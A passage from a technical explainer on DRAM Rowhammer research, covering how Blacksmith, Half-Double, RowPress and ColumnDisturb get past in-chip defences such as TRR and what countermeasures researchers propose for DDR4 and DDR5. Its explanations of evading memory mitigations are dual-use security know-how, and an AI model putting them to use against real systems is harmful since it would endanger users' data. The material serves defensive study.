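If a pair has a phase of 3, an amplitude of 2 and a period of 16 accesses, the pattern hammers it twice starting at position 3, twice more starting at position 19, and so on. Other pairs with their own frequencies, phases and amplitudes fill the gaps. As in TRRespass, the fuzzer checks for flips around every row to identify which rows caused them, rather than designating decoys in advance.

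These three properties are useful against TRR because it also runs on a cycle. It samples at certain points and makes mitigating refreshes after a fixed number of refresh commands. A uniform pattern keeps the aggressor rows active throughout the cycle, including when the chip is sampling. In a non-uniform pattern, a burst can have the same period as the TRR cycle and fall into the same unmonitored stretch every time. The phase determines when the burst begins, and the amplitude determines whether it ends before sampling resumes. Given the designs that Hassan and colleagues found, an attacker has to hammer early in the cycle on manufacturer B's chips and late on manufacturer C's, so the same burst could work on both with a different phase.

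Jattke and colleagues ran Blacksmith for 12 hours on each of their 40 modules, using ordinary desktop computers, and compared it with TRRespass on the same modules.

| | TRRespass | Blacksmith |
|---|---|---|
| Modules with bit flips | 15 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Flips from the best patterns, all modules together | 13,425 | about 1.17 million |

Blacksmith produced 87 times as many flips, but most were on one manufacturer's modules. The number of flips per module, in 256 megabytes of memory, ranged from 14 to 138,601. On 30 modules, the researchers found flips that could be used to corrupt a cryptographic key, and on 15 they found flips that could be used to bypass the password check of the Linux program *sudo*. On several others, they found no flips usable in any of the three attacks they considered.

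The researchers also tested 19 chips of LPDDR4X, a low-power memory for mobile devices, and flipped bits on 16. The other three were all made in 2020 by one manufacturer. The researchers examined one of these by hand and found that it made a mitigating refresh on about every tenth refresh command but occasionally skipped one, which left about 20 refresh intervals in a row unprotected. Blacksmith had missed this gap because its settings limited each burst to a single interval. A pattern with bursts of ten intervals flipped bits once it was aligned with the gap, which took 40 attempts. A fuzzer can test many modules quickly, but it explores only the patterns its developers allow, so manual analysis can find attacks that it misses.

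*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used non-uniform patterns to evade the TRR in GDDR6 graphics memory, and later attacks on DDR5 also use them.

### Small trackers, secrecy and the manufacturers' replies

The DDR4 designs differ in many details, but all of them track too few rows. According to Hassan and colleagues, up to 149 activations of a bank fit between two refresh commands, or about 1.22 million in 64 milliseconds. They cite 10,000 activations of each aggressor row as a typical minimum for a flip in DDR4. The number of rows that an attacker could bring to this level in one window is therefore

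149 × 8,192 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 122

A tracker that identifies every such row by counting needs room for roughly that many rows, and more if it must act well before the limit. Manufacturer A's table held 16 rows and manufacturer B's sampler held only one. Jattke and colleagues estimated from their own patterns that the samplers in their modules held between 4 and 28 rows, though their method tends to overestimate. A tracker this small can work well against the patterns its designers had in mind, but an attacker who knows its rules can time accesses so that the aggressor rows are never in the table when a targeted refresh occurs.

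Keeping those rules secret made them harder to find but didn't protect the chips for long. Hassan and colleagues recovered the most important ones from the outside, and the fuzzers didn't need them. Secrecy also prevented customers from checking the claim that their memory was free of Rowhammer. By the time researchers disproved it, the chips were in computers and phones, where nobody could change their TRR logic. All three research groups that examined the hidden designs argued for defences whose guarantees outsiders can verify. Jattke and colleagues add that a deterministic defence must account for every activation, and that designers should expect attackers to adapt to any defence. A larger table with a sound counting rule could be safe even if its design were public.

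Frigo and colleagues informed the affected companies in November 2019 and published their results in March 2020. They reported that the disclosure had set off an industry-wide effort, but they expected effective countermeasures to take time. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre passed the Blacksmith results to memory makers, computer manufacturers and cloud providers in the second quarter of 2021, and the researchers published them that November. The vulnerability received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2021).

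Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Intel, AMD, Microsoft, Oracle and Google all confirmed receiving the Blacksmith findings. SK Hynix discussed the LPDDR4X results with the researchers, and Intel discussed a possible countermeasure, but none of the companies told them what it planned to do. Some major companies began testing their own devices with Blacksmith. A fourth memory maker, whose chips the researchers had not studied, asked them to try the fuzzer on its products. The first bit flips appeared after 13 minutes on one device, 28 minutes on another and less than four hours on the third.

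## Half-Double and bit flips two rows away

The DDR4 attacks described so far all kept the aggressor rows out of the sampler's record. Half-Double works even when TRR identifies every aggressor row correctly, because TRR's own refreshes help flip the bits.

The attack relies on disturbance that reaches beyond the adjacent row. Google's *Introducing Half-Double* (2021) describes three consecutive rows, A, B and C. A very large number of accesses to A and a few dozen to B flipped bits in C. According to TechTarget, the Google researchers saw these errors in recent generations of chips but not in older ones. They inferred that coupling between rows becomes stronger and reaches further as cells shrink. Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues traced the role of TRR and built a complete attack in *Half-Double* (2022). They took the name from a crochet stitch taller than a single but shorter than a double.

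### One round of the attack

If row 3 is the victim in a group of five adjacent rows numbered 1 to 5, rows 2 and 4 are the near rows, and rows 1 and 5 are the far rows.

1. The attacker activates rows 1 and 5 in turn, many thousands of times. This strongly disturbs rows 2 and 4, and slightly disturbs row 3.
2. The sampler correctly records rows 1 and 5 as aggressors.
3. The chip refreshes their neighbours, including rows 2 and 4, and so saves the data in those rows.
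4. Refreshing a row means activating it. Rows 2 and 4 both lie next to row 3, so each of these refreshes disturbs row 3.
5. The chip doesn't refresh row 3, because row 3 isn't adjacent to either recorded aggressor. The disturbance builds up until row 3's next ordinary refresh.

The attacker never has to access rows 2, 3 or 4, and the chip doesn't have to make many mitigating refreshes. Of the DDR4 designs that Hassan and colleagues examined, the one that made them least often made one on every 17th refresh command, or about 480 in a refresh window. If all of them went to the neighbours of rows 1 and 5, rows 2 and 4 would receive about 480 activations between them, more than the attack needed in the following tests.

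### Why both rows are necessary

Kogler and colleagues measured the effect on a DDR4 module with a programmable test board. They switched off refresh and activated the near rows themselves instead of relying on TRR to do it. The activation counts below are totals for both near rows or both far rows, and the results cover 32 victim rows.

| Activations of the near rows | Activations of the far rows | Result |
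|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | none | 2 flips, in 1 row |
| 36,000 | none | flips in all 32 rows |
| none | 4,000,000 | 1 flip |
| 256 | 950,016 | 139 flips, in all 32 rows |
| 32 | 950,240 | 82 flips, in 29 rows |

The board could make about 950,000 activations in 64 milliseconds, so hammering only the far rows could not have flipped a bit within a normal refresh window. Hammering the near and far rows together disturbs the victim more than the sum of their separate effects. In the fourth line of the table, the near rows received 1.4 percent of the activations they needed to flip a bit on their own, and the far rows received 24 percent. If the effects simply added, the victim would have received about a quarter of the disturbance required for the first flip, yet every victim row had at least one. Google described this as a "non-linear gating effect", in which accesses to the near row seem to carry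 the far row's disturbance to the victim.

The number of near activations has surprisingly little effect on the number of flips. Cutting near activations from 16,384 to 256 reduced the flips only from 173 to 139. Halving the attack to 32 milliseconds, which also halved the activations of all four rows, left just five flips.

These tests show that a few near activations are enough, but they don't show that TRR supplies them in an ordinary device. To test that, the researchers used a development platform with LPDDR4X memory, on which they could switch off refresh for 192 of every 256 milliseconds. With refresh off, hammering the far rows produced hardly any flips. Adding occasional accesses to the near rows brought the flips back, and more accesses caused more flips. The researchers then replaced the far rows with decoys and kept the near accesses at the same rate. As they lowered that rate,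 the flips stopped sooner than they did with the far rows in the pattern. Switching off refresh stopped ordinary refreshes as well as TRR, but an ordinary refresh activates each near row only once per window, too rarely to explain the difference.

### The affected devices and the Chromebook attack

Kogler and colleagues tested 13 devices and memory modules and found Half-Double flips on seven:

- two of three DDR4 modules, one of them only when they doubled the refresh window to 128 milliseconds
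- two Chromebooks of the same model
- three phones, a Pixel 3, an HTC U11 and a OnePlus 5T

Two Samsung phones and three PCs showed no flips. This doesn't prove that their memory is safe, because the researchers didn't know the internal order of the rows and may have hammered the wrong ones.

The number of flips varied widely even between two identical Chromebooks. In tests of similar length, one had 2,614 flips and the other 67. The researchers had set the memory to bypass the processor's cache for these tests. When they flushed the cache instead, which is slower, the counts fell to 113 and 7. On the more susceptible Chromebook, many-sided patterns of the TRRespass type with up to 20 rows flipped no bits, while Half-Double flipped 956 in the same time. TRR had evidently stopped the patterns that rely on overfilling its table, but its refreshes helped Half-Double flip bits.

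The complete attack ran on this Chromebook with all updates installed. A program without special privileges gained read and write access to the entire memory in less than 45 minutes on average. The memory chips had error correction, which repaired single wrong bits, so the attack had to flip two bits in the same block of data. Producing a useful error took 23 minutes on average. The researchers estimated that this step would take 4.0 to 6.4 hours on the other Chromebook, the HTC U11 and the OnePlus 5T.

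Agreements with the memory makers prevented some of the researchers from disclosing how the makers responded or whether their countermeasures worked. Google said it was working on solutions with JEDEC, the organisation that sets memory standards.

A later test suggests that susceptibility depends on the chip design. *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* (2025) tested Half-Double on two DDR4 modules from SK Hynix and two from Samsung. Only the SK Hynix modules had Half-Double flips, and they had far fewer than under double-sided hammering. Four modules are too small a sample to compare the manufacturers.

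### The blast radius and the cost of wider refresh

The blast radius is the distance, in rows, from an aggressor row to the farthest row where it can flip bits. A defence that assumes a blast radius of one refreshes two rows per aggressor, one on each side, and a defence that assumes a radius of two refreshes four. The DDR5 standard allows for a radius of up to four, according to *PVAC*, while *Rowhammer on Commodity Operating Systems* (2022) cites measurements of up to six.

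Half-Double makes the radius harder to measure because a designer also has to test combinations of rows. A manufacturer that hammered only the far rows of the DDR4 module above would have found no flips within a refresh window and concluded that the radius was one.

For the next generation of chips, Kogler and colleagues proposed extending TRR to rows two away, perhaps refreshing them less often than the adjacent ones. *AutoRFM* (Qureshi, 2025) puts the time for four of the extra refreshes at about 200 nanoseconds. *MIRZA* (Taneja, Hajiabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses 280 nanoseconds, more than two thirds of the 410 that a DDR5 refresh command lasts. Chips therefore typically deal with one aggressor only every four to eight refresh commands, to leave enough time for ordinary refreshes.

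This delay weakens the defence. MINT, the tracker proposed by Qureshi and colleagues, picks one activation at random between mitigations and refreshes the neighbours of the activated row. Taneja and colleagues calculate that it protects chips with double-sided thresholds as low as 1,500 if it mitigates on every refresh command. That limit rises to 5,800 with one mitigation every four commands, and to 11,600 with one every eight. Some recent DDR5 chips have thresholds of about 5,000, so MINT would not protect them at either of these slower rates.

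*Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* found that chips can often restore enough charge in much less than the standard refresh time. Shortening the mitigating refreshes would cut the total time spent on them by 43 percent in one SK Hynix module and 28 percent in one Samsung module, even after allowing for the slightly lower thresholds that result. But when the experimenters gave rows in a Samsung module thousands of consecutive short refreshes, some cells lost their data without any hammering. A chip would therefore still need occasional full refreshes.

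### Counting the refreshes

Refreshing more rows also creates more activations. If an attacker hammers row 1 and the chip refreshes rows 2 and 3, the refreshes of row 3 disturb row 4, three rows from the one being hammered. Qureshi and colleagues calculate that an attacker who hammers a single row can cause up to 8,192 refreshes of its neighbours in one window if the chip makes a mitigating refresh on every refresh command. The controller sends no activate commands for these refreshes, so a tracker that monitors only those commands misses them all.

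One solution is to count mitigating refreshes as activations. If the defence refreshes a row too often, it then treats that row as an aggressor and refreshes its neighbours. *ABACuS* (2023), a design for counters in the memory controller, does this and also refreshes every row within the blast radius.

A defence has to refresh every row within the blast radius, and also count those refreshes as activations to protect the rows beyond it. A defence that counted its own refreshes but assumed a blast radius of one could still fail. In the DDR4 module that Kogler and colleagues tested, double-sided hammering needed about 9,000 activations of each near row for the first flip, so a cautious defence might refresh a row's neighbours after every 4,500 activations. The two far rows can each receive about 475,000 activations in a window, which would cause some 105 refreshes of each near row. That is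 far below 4,500, so the defence would not refresh the victim. Yet the researchers flipped bits in 31 of the 32 victim rows with only 64 activations of each near row.

Trackers without counters can use chance instead. MINT randomly picks one of the 73 activations that fit between two refresh commands. Qureshi and colleagues add one more option, which is to refresh the rows one step further from the aggressor it dealt with last. If MINT picks this option repeatedly, the refreshes move further out each time. The option raises the single-sided threshold that MINT can handle only from 2,763 to 2,800, whereas without it the threshold would be 8,192.

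Repeated mitigations in the same area can keep that part of the chip busy for several rounds. To avoid this, Qureshi proposes Fractal Mitigation, which always refreshes the adjacent rows and refreshes rows at a greater distance *d* with probability 2^(1 − *d*), or one half for rows two away and one quarter for rows three away. From distance two outwards these probabilities add up to one, so on average the chip refreshes one additional pair of rows, the same number as with a fixed radius of two.

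*Scalable and Secure Row-Swap* (2022) points out that a defence in the memory controller can't tell which counters a refresh should raise unless it knows the internal order of the rows. An alternative, which Kogler and colleagues also suggest, is to move a heavily used row to a random place in the bank. The attacker then can't keep disturbing the same victim, and the controller doesn't need to know which rows are neighbours.

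### Counting by victim row

All these counting defences record how often a row has been activated, although what matters is how much disturbance its neighbours have received. *PVAC*, a design from Seoul National University, reverses this. Each row has a counter for the activations around it. With a blast radius of two, an activation of row 3 has these effects:

- The counter of row 3 returns to zero, because the activation has restored its charge.
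- The counters of rows 1, 2, 4 and 5 each rise by one.
- If one of them reaches a set limit, the chip refreshes that row.

A mitigating refresh follows the same rules, so in a Half-Double attack, every activation of a far row and every refresh of a near row adds one to the victim's counter. On the DDR4 module above, even a limit of 18,000 would make the chip refresh the victim about 50 times during the 950,000 activations. The first Half-Double flips on that module required nearly 300,000 activations. PVAC refreshes the victim more often than necessary in this case, because it gives a distant activation the same weight as an adjacent one.

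Per-row activation counting (PRAC), an optional DDR5 feature, counts the activations of each aggressor row and pauses memory traffic when a count reaches a limit. With a blast radius of two, four aggressors can disturb the same victim. If the victim can tolerate *N* activations in total, PRAC must set its limit for each aggressor below *N* ÷ 4, even if the other three are idle. PVAC counts the total for each victim, so it can use a limit close to *N*.

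The designers calculated safe limits against an attacker who knows the defence and spreads activations over many rows, abandoning each row when the chip refreshes it. They included Chronus, an improved PRAC that can handle all rows over the limit in one pause. The ranges cover different numbers of refresh commands per pause.

| Activations a victim can tolerate | Limit for PVAC | Limit for Chronus | Limit for PRAC |
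|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,015–2,032 | 511 | 495–503 |
| 128 | 85–108 | 31 | 3–19 |
| 64 | 43 | 15 | 2, in one configuration only |
| 32 | 11 | 7 | none is safe |

A higher limit means that ordinary programs trigger fewer pauses, and the last line shows that PVAC could protect cells too sensitive for PRAC. These results come from a mathematical model, not a manufactured chip. They also depend on the assumed blast radius of two, since a row three away from the aggressor would receive disturbance that its counter doesn't record. Each activation has to change five counters, which PVAC keeps in a small separate array. The designers estimate that the update takes 35 nanoseconds, which fits into the 48 nanoseconds between activations, and that there would still be time with a radius of four.

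## RowPress and bit flips from rows kept open

The counters described so far add one for each activation, however long the row stays open. This fits the experiments of 2014, in which Kim and colleagues opened a DDR3 row once, read it many times and flipped no bits. But a row also slowly disturbs its neighbours for as long as it stays open. *RowPress* (Luo, Olgun and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this effect on DDR4 chips and named it. The effect lets an attacker flip bits with far fewer activations than a counter's threshold.

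### How open time replaces activations

The researchers tested 164 chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. They repeatedly opened a row, keeping it open for a fixed time between 36 nanoseconds and 30 milliseconds, and looked for the smallest number of activations that flipped a bit in an adjacent row. The 36-nanosecond test, at about the shortest time DDR4 allows, is ordinary single-sided hammering. They switched off refresh, which also disabled TRR, and kept each test under 60 milliseconds so that normal leakage would not affect the results.

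In normal use, a controller has to close a row before each refresh command, which in DDR4 comes every 7.8 microseconds. The standard lets it postpone up to eight of these commands, so a row can stay open for at most 70.2 microseconds. The table shows the factor by which keeping a row open longer than 36 nanoseconds reduced the number of activations needed to flip a bit, with the largest reduction in brackets.

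| Open time per activation | At 50 °C | At 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 microseconds | 21 times fewer (59) | 48 times fewer (122) |
| 70.2 microseconds | 190 times fewer (537) | 438 times fewer (1,106) |

Once a row stays open for several microseconds, the total open time matters more than the number of activations. In Samsung's chips at 50 °C, a single activation had to last 43.3 milliseconds on average to flip a bit. With 10,000 activations, each had to last 4.3 microseconds, which again adds up to 43 milliseconds.

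In the extreme case, a single activation is enough to flip bits. When a row stayed open for 30 milliseconds, this happened in 13.1 percent of the rows that had flips at 50 °C, and in 82.8 percent at 80 °C. A working computer would never leave a row open that long, because it has to refresh the memory.

Two of the twelve chip designs had no flips at 50 °C when rows were kept open for more than 336 nanoseconds. Newer designs tended to be more vulnerable. In three successive versions of a Samsung chip, the share of rows with RowPress flips rose from under 60 percent to under 80 percent and then to almost 100 percent.

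### Different cells and directions

RowPress is distinct from Rowhammer and tends to flip different cells. When rows stayed open for 7.8 microseconds or more, fewer than 0.013 percent of the cells that flipped first under RowPress were also among the first to flip under Rowhammer, and fewer than 0.34 percent were among the cells that lost their data through ordinary leakage.

RowPress and Rowhammer also tended to flip bits in opposite directions. With the test data that Luo and colleagues used, Rowhammer mostly turned 0 into 1. When rows were kept open for a long time, all flips in most Samsung and SK Hynix designs went from 1 to 0, as did about three quarters of the flips in two Micron designs. A third Micron design showed the opposite trend, possibly because its cells represent 0 and 1 differently.

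Heat makes RowPress much worse. When rows were kept open for 7.8 microseconds, chips at 80 °C needed only 32 to 59 percent as many activations to flip a bit as they did at 50 °C, depending on the manufacturer. At 80 °C and open times above 7.8 microseconds, using a single aggressor row took fewer activations than hammering from both sides in almost all designs.

Error correction doesn't solve the problem. Some 64-bit words had as many as 25 flipped bits, far more than a SECDED code can correct or reliably detect.

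### RowPress on a PC with TRR

The researchers then tried RowPress on an Intel desktop PC whose Samsung DDR4 module had TRR. A program can't directly make the controller keep a row open, but if it reads many different parts of the row in succession, the controller leaves the row open to serve those reads. The test program did this, and it also used decoy rows to divert TRR, as Hassan and colleagues had done. The table gives the number of flips in 1,500 victim rows, with the most effective open time for each line.

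| Activations of each aggressor row per round | Ordinary hammering | RowPress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 83 |
| 3 | 0 | 436 |
| 4 | 8 | 258 |

Keeping rows open longer increased bit flips only up to a point. With four activations per round, reading 16 parts of the row each time produced 258 flips, but reading 48 produced two. The researchers suspect that the longer pattern was harder to synchronise with refresh and activated the aggressor rows too rarely. They also note that the extra reads may make the aggressors harder for TRR to detect, so some of the improvement may come from evading the defence rather than stronger disturbance.

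### What a counter set for 3,000 activations misses

Suppose a chip flips a bit after 3,000 rapid activations, and a defence refreshes the neighbours of any row just before its counter reaches 3,000. If the attacker keeps the row open longer, the bit flips while the counter is still well below its limit:

| Open time per activation | Activations needed for a flip |
|---|---|
| 36 nanoseconds | 3,000 |
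| 186 nanoseconds | 1,857 |
| 636 nanoseconds | 1,257 |
| 7.8 microseconds | about 170 |
| 70.2 microseconds | about 19 |

The second and third lines use the reductions that Luo and colleagues derived from one Samsung design. The last two use their averages for all chips at 80 °C, measured against the most effective form of ordinary hammering. At 7.8 microseconds, the counter has reached less than 6 percent of its limit when the bit flips. The bit would also flip long before the counter reached a more cautious limit of 1,500.

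The example assumes that these ratios hold for a chip this sensitive, which is uncertain because Rowhammer and RowPress affect different cells and could worsen at different rates. The average rows in the tests were much less sensitive. At 50 °C, they needed more than 5,000 activations even at an open time of 7.8 microseconds.

RowPress needs fewer activations than rapid hammering but takes longer. The 170 long activations take about 1.3 milliseconds, roughly nine times as long as 3,000 rapid ones. An attacker would use RowPress to stay below a counter's limit, and the attack still fits easily within a refresh window.

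### Closing rows early and lowering the limit

The controller can limit how long any row stays open, but this works on its own only if it closes every row after 36 nanoseconds, the minimum open time. The disturbance starts to grow as soon as a row stays open longer. Programs that read a row piece by piece would then have to keep reopening it. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, one program slowed down by 34.1 percent. The repeated activations could also make a harmless program hammer neighbouring rows.

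Lowering the counter's limit without restricting how long rows stay open is no better. In the most sensitive chip tested, keeping a row open for 70.2 microseconds reduced the number of activations needed to flip a bit by a factor of 364, so the limit of 3,000 would have to fall to 8.

The researchers therefore combined the two measures. The controller closes rows after a moderate time, and the defence uses the threshold for that open time. They tested this with two existing defences designed for a threshold of 1,000 activations. Graphene counts activations in a table, while PARA refreshes the neighbours of randomly chosen activated rows. The results table shows the average additional slowdown over the same defence without RowPress protection.

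| Longest open time | Reduced threshold | Graphene | PARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 ns | 1,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 96 ns | 724 | −0.63% | 4.5% |
| 186 ns | 619 | −0.49% | 6.0% |
| 636 ns | 419 | 0.60% | 12.9% |

A negative number means the programs ran slightly faster, because closing rows early shared the memory more evenly between processor cores. PARA slows programs down more at longer open times because it must refresh rows more often to protect against the lower threshold.

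These averages cover programs that early closure affects very differently. *ImPress* (Qureshi, Saxena and Jaleel, 2024) found that it hardly affected the standard SPEC programs, but programs that stream through long stretches of memory slowed down by 10 percent on average when rows had to close after 66 nanoseconds. The approach also fails for trackers inside the memory chip, because the chip has no information about the limit the controller enforces and can't adjust its threshold to match.

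### Converting open time into activations

ImPress leaves rows open and counts the time instead. The shortest time between two activations of a bank is 48 nanoseconds in its calculations, including 12 to close the row. When a row closes, the defence adds

(open time + 12) ÷ 48

to its counter. An open time of 36 nanoseconds adds 1, and an open time of 84 adds 2. A row open for 7.8 microseconds adds about 163, so a counter with a limit of 3,000 reaches it on the 19th activation, long before the 170 needed for a flip in the example.

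The formula counts all the time a row is open as if the attacker had spent it hammering. This leaves a safety margin, since RowPress did less than half as much damage per unit of time as Rowhammer in all the chips that Qureshi and colleagues considered. However, a row that stays open for harmless reasons triggers more refreshes than necessary.

Fractions of an activation matter too. A simpler version of ImPress counts only whole 48-nanosecond periods. An attacker can time the accesses so that almost a full period goes uncounted on each activation, which could halve the threshold the defence can handle. The full version stores the fraction in seven extra bits per counter. Qureshi and colleagues compared it with early closure for Graphene at a threshold of 4,000:

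| | Early closure and a lower limit | ImPress |
|---|---|---|
| Longest open time | 84 ns | no added limit |
| Storage for the tracker | 2 times as much | 1.25 times as much |
| Additional activations | 56% | 1% |
| Additional memory energy | 6% | 1% |

Graphene with ImPress slowed programs negligibly. At a threshold of 1,000, PARA slowed programs by 1.5 percent without RowPress protection, 7.7 percent with ImPress and 8.9 percent with early closure. ImPress also works inside the memory chip, including with PRAC, which keeps a counter for every row.

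The right conversion depends on measurements. DSAC, an earlier tracker, gives a row a weight of only about 8 for staying open for 256 activation periods, while Qureshi and colleagues calculate that it should be about 122. *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (2026) presents a model that predicts the effect of open time much more accurately than the formulas in DSAC and ImPress. A more accurate model could avoid unnecessary refreshes, provided it never underestimates the damage.

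*ScaleDisturb* (2026) reports that attackers can also increase the disturbance by keeping the two aggressor rows open for unequal times. If the rows are open for 100 periods in total, ImPress adds 50 to each counter when the times are equal, but 75 to one and 25 to the other when one row stays open three times as long. The uneven pattern brings one counter to its limit sooner, but the sum of the two counters stays the same even if the victim row is disturbed more. Designers would need to test uneven patterns before choosing a limit.

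### Is it safe to leave RowPress to the controller?

Some newer designs don't address RowPress themselves. Taneja and Qureshi exclude it from the threat model for FiRM, their 2026 defence in the memory controller, because the controller's policy for closing rows can handle it. They cite *ImPress* for this, although that paper mostly describes the drawbacks of closing rows early.

FiRM's default setting is for a double-sided threshold of 3,000, and its deterministic version allows up to 2,993 activations of a row before it refreshes the neighbours. If the controller closes rows after 186 nanoseconds, a threshold of 3,000 falls to 1,857, and FiRM would refresh too late. Recent DDR5 chips have thresholds of at least 5,000. Applying ratios from DDR4 gives only a rough indication of how these would fall. A threshold of 5,000 would drop to about 3,100 at 186 nanoseconds, which is just high enough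 for FiRM, and to about 2,100 at 636 nanoseconds, which is too low.

Ordinary controllers don't necessarily enforce a fixed limit on how long a row stays open, either. The controller examined in *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025) uses an adaptive policy by default. It closes rows sooner if open rows often delay other accesses, and later if it has been closing them too early. Luo and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit such a policy by choosing accesses that make the controller keep a row open.

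A defence can therefore safely leave RowPress to the closure policy only if the policy strictly limits how long a row stays open and the defence uses the threshold that applies at that limit. FiRM could meet both conditions, or use ImPress's conversion, because the controller itself opens and closes the rows.

### ColumnDisturb and flips hundreds of rows away

Rowhammer and RowPress affect rows close to the aggressor. In *ColumnDisturb*, Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) found a third kind of disturbance, which travels along the bitlines and can reach thousands of rows.

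A bank consists of subarrays, which are blocks of 512 to 1,024 rows in the tested chips. Neighbouring subarrays share the amplifiers at the ends of their bitlines. When a row opens, its data set the voltage on every bitline in its own subarray and on half the bitlines in each neighbouring one. Cells in closed rows are connected to these bitlines through transistors that leak slightly even when switched off. If a bitline stays at a low voltage, a cell on it that stores a 1 can lose its charge. The researchers suspect leakage through the transistor or the insulation around the capacitor, but haven't confirmed the cause.

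The researchers tested 216 DDR4 chips from the three large manufacturers and four chips of HBM2, an older memory for accelerators. All were vulnerable when refresh was off for long enough. To isolate the effect, they excluded the eight rows nearest the aggressor and all cells that lost their data without any accesses. In one Samsung module, after 16 seconds without refresh, all 3,072 rows in three neighbouring subarrays had bit flips, while subarrays further away had none. Every flip went from 1 to 0.

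Most of these flips took much longer than a refresh window. But in one Micron module at 85 °C, at least four cells flipped after 63.6 milliseconds, just within DDR4's 64-millisecond window. The affected rows were 374 to 446 rows from the aggressor. Newer chips tended to be more sensitive, and in one SK Hynix series the shortest time to a flip fell to a fifth of its earlier value.

Refreshing a few neighbours cannot protect rows so far away. Current designs cover at most eight rows, and refreshing 3,072 in succession would block the bank for about 215 microseconds. Adapting PRAC would also add high overhead. In *ColumnKeeper*, Kakolyris, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) put the current threshold at a total of about a million activations across a subarray. An attacker could spread these over 1,024 rows, so PRAC would have to refresh three whole subarrays whenever any row reached about 1,000 activations.

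Their own defence, ColumnKeeper, counts activations for each subarray instead. One version has two counters per subarray, one for the odd bitlines and one for the even, because an activation in a neighbouring subarray affects only half of the bitlines. Whenever either counter reaches its limit, the defence refreshes the next row in that subarray, so that it gets through all the rows before any of their bits can flip. Another version picks activations at random and needs no counters.

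| ColumnDisturb threshold | Slowdown with counters | Slowdown with random selection | Slowdown with faster refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million activations | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.03% |
| 128,000 activations | 1.70% | 2.73% | more than 50% |

At the sensitivity measured so far, refreshing DDR4 very slightly more often is the solution with the least overhead. DDR5 already refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, half the time the fastest flip took, though Yüksel and colleagues did not test DDR5 chips. Faster refresh becomes impractical only if the time needed to cause a flip falls considerably.

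The threshold of a million is 63.6 milliseconds divided by the shortest time between activations. In the experiment, the aggressor row stayed open for 70.2 microseconds at a time, so only about 900 activations fitted into the 63.6 milliseconds. A defence against ColumnDisturb that counts activations therefore also has to account for how long each row stays open.

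## DDR5 chips and the Phoenix attack

DDR4's defences had failed, but several changes in DDR5 gave reason to expect better protection. Its refresh window is half as long as DDR4's. Manufacturers also improved the TRR logic in their chips and added on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the chip and is invisible to the controller. The DDR5 standard introduced refresh management (RFM), a command the controller uses to give a busy chip extra time for mitigating refreshes. According to *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (2022), this extra time was meant to let TRR refresh every potential victim row.

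For about four years DDR5 did hold up well, until researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix in September 2025.

### ZenHammer's ten DDR5 modules

ZenHammer produced the first DDR5 bit flips in 2024. Jattke and colleagues ran the attack on ten randomly chosen DDR5 modules in a PC with a Ryzen 7 7700X, an AMD Zen 4 processor. Nine showed no flips. On the tenth, the fuzzer found 109 working patterns, and the best of them flipped 41,995 bits in 256 megabytes, more than on all but one of the DDR4 modules tested. The module dated from 2021, and its label in the paper, S1, suggests that Samsung made the chips.

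The researchers named better mitigations, on-die ECC and the shorter refresh window as possible reasons for the nine failures, but couldn't tell which mattered.

AMD published its response on 25 March 2024, when the embargo ended. It was still assessing the DDR5 result and referred customers to the makers of their memory or computers, because susceptibility depends on the memory and its settings. Besides faster refresh, its suggestions included using error-correcting memory, switching off postponed refresh, and using processors whose controllers support RFM. In April it added desktop and laptop processors to the list, including the Ryzen 7000 series, which the 7700X belongs to.

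### Cells as sensitive as before

The nine resistant modules may have resisted because DDR5 cells are sturdier than DDR4 cells. Testing this requires hammering with refresh and TRR switched off, which ordinary desktop processors don't allow. In *REFault* (2025), Gloor, Jattke and Razavi got around this with a cheap circuit board placed between the memory module and its slot. The board forces one of the command wires to a high voltage for 10 milliseconds at a time. During that time, the chip decodes every refresh command as a harmless precharge command, so TRR has no time to act.

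The forced wire also alters the row addresses, so double-sided hammering worked only on chips whose internal row numbering allowed it. The researchers measured 128 rows on one Samsung and one Micron module. The most sensitive row on each flipped after 16,000 activations of each aggressor, and the averages were 22,000 for Samsung and 21,000 for Micron. Gloor and colleagues concluded that the cells were no more resistant to hammering than DDR4's and that the chips' resistance came from their defences.

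A sample of 128 rows is very small compared with the 65,536 in a bank, so the modules probably contain rows more sensitive than those sampled. The result is therefore compatible with the thresholds of 5,000 to 12,000 that Taneja and Qureshi give for recent DDR5 chips.

### Do processors send refresh management commands?

RFM was another possible explanation. In *McSee* (2025), Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues connected a high-speed oscilloscope to the memory bus and decoded the commands the controller sent. They ran Rowhammer workloads on Intel's Alder Lake and Raptor Lake processors and on AMD's Zen 4, and saw no RFM commands.

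This doesn't necessarily contradict AMD's list, because a controller can support a command without sending it, and AMD's bulletin gives no information about when its controllers send RFM commands. The modules may be part of the reason. *McSee* found that 55 percent of 29 DDR5 modules advertised valid RFM settings, but only 14 percent required the commands. The DDR5 standard obliges controllers to send them when a bank receives too many activations, presumably only if the module requires them. If so, a processor could support RFM and follow the standard without ever sending the commands to most of the memory on sale.

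The tested systems did not use RFM, which was supposed to make TRR secure by giving the chips extra time for mitigating refreshes. The chips had to fit all these refreshes into ordinary refresh commands, as in DDR4. Since DDR5 also used the same cells as DDR4, the most likely explanation for its resistance was a better sampler.

### A cycle of 128 refresh intervals

To study the sampler, the Phoenix team needed to send individual commands to the memory. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* (2025) describes two open-source boards Google developed for this purpose with the engineering company Antmicro, one for server modules and one for the smaller modules used in laptops. Each is built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured to act as a memory controller. According to Jattke, getting the server board to work reliably took about a year of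 one person's time, and analysing the TRR designs took another half year.

The team detected mitigating refreshes as Hassan and colleagues had done on DDR4, by checking whether leaky rows kept their data. But the older method examines individual activations, and the DDR5 sampler turned out to change its behaviour over far too many of them. The team therefore began with whole refresh intervals:

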